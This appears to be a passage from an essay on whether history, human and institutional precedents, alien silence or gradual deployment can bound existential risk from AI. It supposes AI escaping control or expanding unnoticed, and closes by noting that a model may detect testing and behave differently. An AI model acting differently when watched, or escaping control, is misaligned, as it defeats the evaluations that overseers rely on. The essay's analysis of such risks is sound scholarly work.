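Many people skip these questions and appeal to history. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, calls AI "the latest in a series of panics" and says all the earlier ones were wrong. An article in Fortune (2026) complains that experts have long predicted that technology would take our jobs and then get rid of us. In a 2023 debate, the AI researcher Yann LeCun mentioned Socrates' fear that writing would ruin people's memories and the Catholic Church's fear that it would lose control of doctrine because of printing.

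Some of Lewis's examples of false alarms, including warnings of famine, overpopulation and peak oil, were not about a new technology. He also makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which he thinks do threaten humanity's existence. If one technology can be an exception, the history of false alarms can't rule out that AI is another.

Few of the older fears were about the end of the world. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) finds no public fear that technology would end the world when coal was industry's only source of power. The closest was a worry among intellectuals that the coal would run out. There are therefore few earlier predictions of technological extinction to learn from, and most date from after 1945.

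There is a better record for warnings about health. The sociologist Allan Mazur reviewed 31 warnings about technology from 1948 to 1971 and judged 18 valid and 13 mistaken, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. He chose old cases so that scientists had had time to settle them. Valid warnings more often came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from officials or campaigners, and more often appeared when the public wasn't already worried about something similar. Warnings about AI are mixed by these standards. Some come from leading scientists and published experiments, but others come from campaigners, and there is already some worry about the subject.

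Critics usually reply that lists like LeCun's suffer from survivorship bias. People remember the warnings about trains and coffee as silly because trains and coffee turned out to be fairly safe. They remember leaded petrol and asbestos as dangers that somebody should have dealt with sooner. Because a list of false alarms leaves out the warnings that proved right, it can't be used to estimate how often alarms are false.

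This reply is correct, but some people extend it to humanity's own survival. If an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) analyses this effect for natural disasters with a simple model. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happened in some past period and Q the chance that humans would have survived it. People who exist afterwards will find the catastrophe in their past with probability

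PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

If a catastrophe has a 50% probability (P) and observers have a 10% chance of surviving it (Q), the chance that survivors find it in their past is only 9%, so the past makes the catastrophe look more than five times rarer than it was. If Q is 90%, that chance is 47%, and the past is a good guide.

If the extended reply means that survival is never evidence of safety, it is too broad, because it would apply to bicycles and refrigerators as much as to AI. It also doesn't account for disasters that would have left survivors. Suppose each of a hundred major inventions had a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that the tail index was 1. Each would then have had a 9% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity but not everyone. Even if humanity had survived all hundred inventions, people would remember about nine such disasters.

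Perhaps one invention in history has led to the deaths of a tenth of the world's people. Ocean-going ships carried European diseases to the Americas after 1492, and by some estimates the resulting deaths reached about that share. One such disaster in a hundred inventions suggests a chance of extinction of about 1 in 900 per invention. This figure is very rough, because the tail index is an assumption and some dangers, such as strangelets, have no smaller versions. It is far below AI researchers' median estimate of 5% for AI, so anyone who accepts their estimate needs to explain how AI differs from earlier inventions. But it is also about a thousand times higher than one in a million, so the historical record can't justify ignoring the risk.

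### Looking for an outside bound on AI

Cosmic rays serve as a natural experiment for colliders because they have often produced harsher versions of the same collisions. AI would need a similar natural experiment to pass the same test. The lack of one would not show that AI is dangerous, since the coldest atoms in physics laboratories have no natural precedent either.

Human intelligence is the obvious precedent for AI. Billions of people have lived, many of them brilliant and some malicious, and none has ended the world. This is some evidence about AI systems that are no more capable than people and no faster or easier to copy. It is little evidence about more capable systems, just as low-energy collisions are little evidence about high-energy ones.

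Humans took control of the planet and drove many other species extinct. *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)* replies that natural selection shaped humans to survive and reproduce, whereas AI systems won't necessarily have the same incentives. This difference makes the human precedent a weaker reason for alarm, but not a reason for reassurance.

Corporations might be a closer match. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, suggests that they are already powerful, goal-directed systems that can do far more than any individual. Grace writes that their goals are "clearly not aligned with human goals" and that they seek power, yet people keep the resulting problems more or less under control. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* objects that the comparison should be with governments, because the American and Chinese governments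 are much more powerful than any company.

Governments have a worse record. In the twentieth century, some killed tens of millions of people, and several built enough nuclear weapons to threaten civilisation. They have not caused human extinction, but they are made of people, who need food and a habitable planet and sometimes refuse orders. A government of AI systems might lack all these restraints. The bound therefore applies best to the kind of AI that worries people least, which still depends on human workers.

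Astronomy may provide another bound. If other civilisations had often built AI that escaped control and spread through space, astronomers might expect to see signs of it, but they have seen none. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a version of this argument by Miller and Felton, who treat the absence of such signs as evidence that civilisations have not repeatedly tried to build a friendly AI and failed. They add that earlier civilisations may have avoided trying because they found it too difficult or dangerous.

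The lack of any sign of alien civilisations could also support alarm about AI. Garrett's *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) considers whether AI destroys civilisations before they settle other planets, which would explain the silence. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues instead that advanced AI could have good reasons to expand quietly, with small probes that would be hard to notice.

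An observation that fits all these stories can't set a useful limit. Physicists can estimate how many cosmic rays have hit the Moon, but nobody knows whether there have been a million other civilisations or none. A runaway AI that reached the Earth long ago might also have prevented humans from evolving, so the fact that none has arrived has the same bias as other evidence from survival.

Gradual deployment is the remaining candidate. Each new model resembles the one before, so developers can learn from how the earlier one behaved. The physicists at Brookhaven similarly drew some reassurance from heavy-ion collisions in older machines. But a billion safe conversations with one model are not a billion independent trials, because every copy could share the same hidden flaw. If developers had released a hundred quite different models without a catastrophe, they could say with 95% confidence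 only that the risk per model was below about 3%. Even that bound would apply only to models like the earlier ones, and the worry is about more capable models.

Developers could strengthen this evidence by making tests harsher than real use, just as some cosmic-ray collisions are more energetic than those in colliders. For example, they could give a model more access and more temptation in a sealed system than any customer would. Good behaviour in such a test would put a partial bound on how badly the model would behave in easier conditions. The comparison with cosmic rays is imperfect, however, because a model may be able to tell that it is being tested and behave differently.
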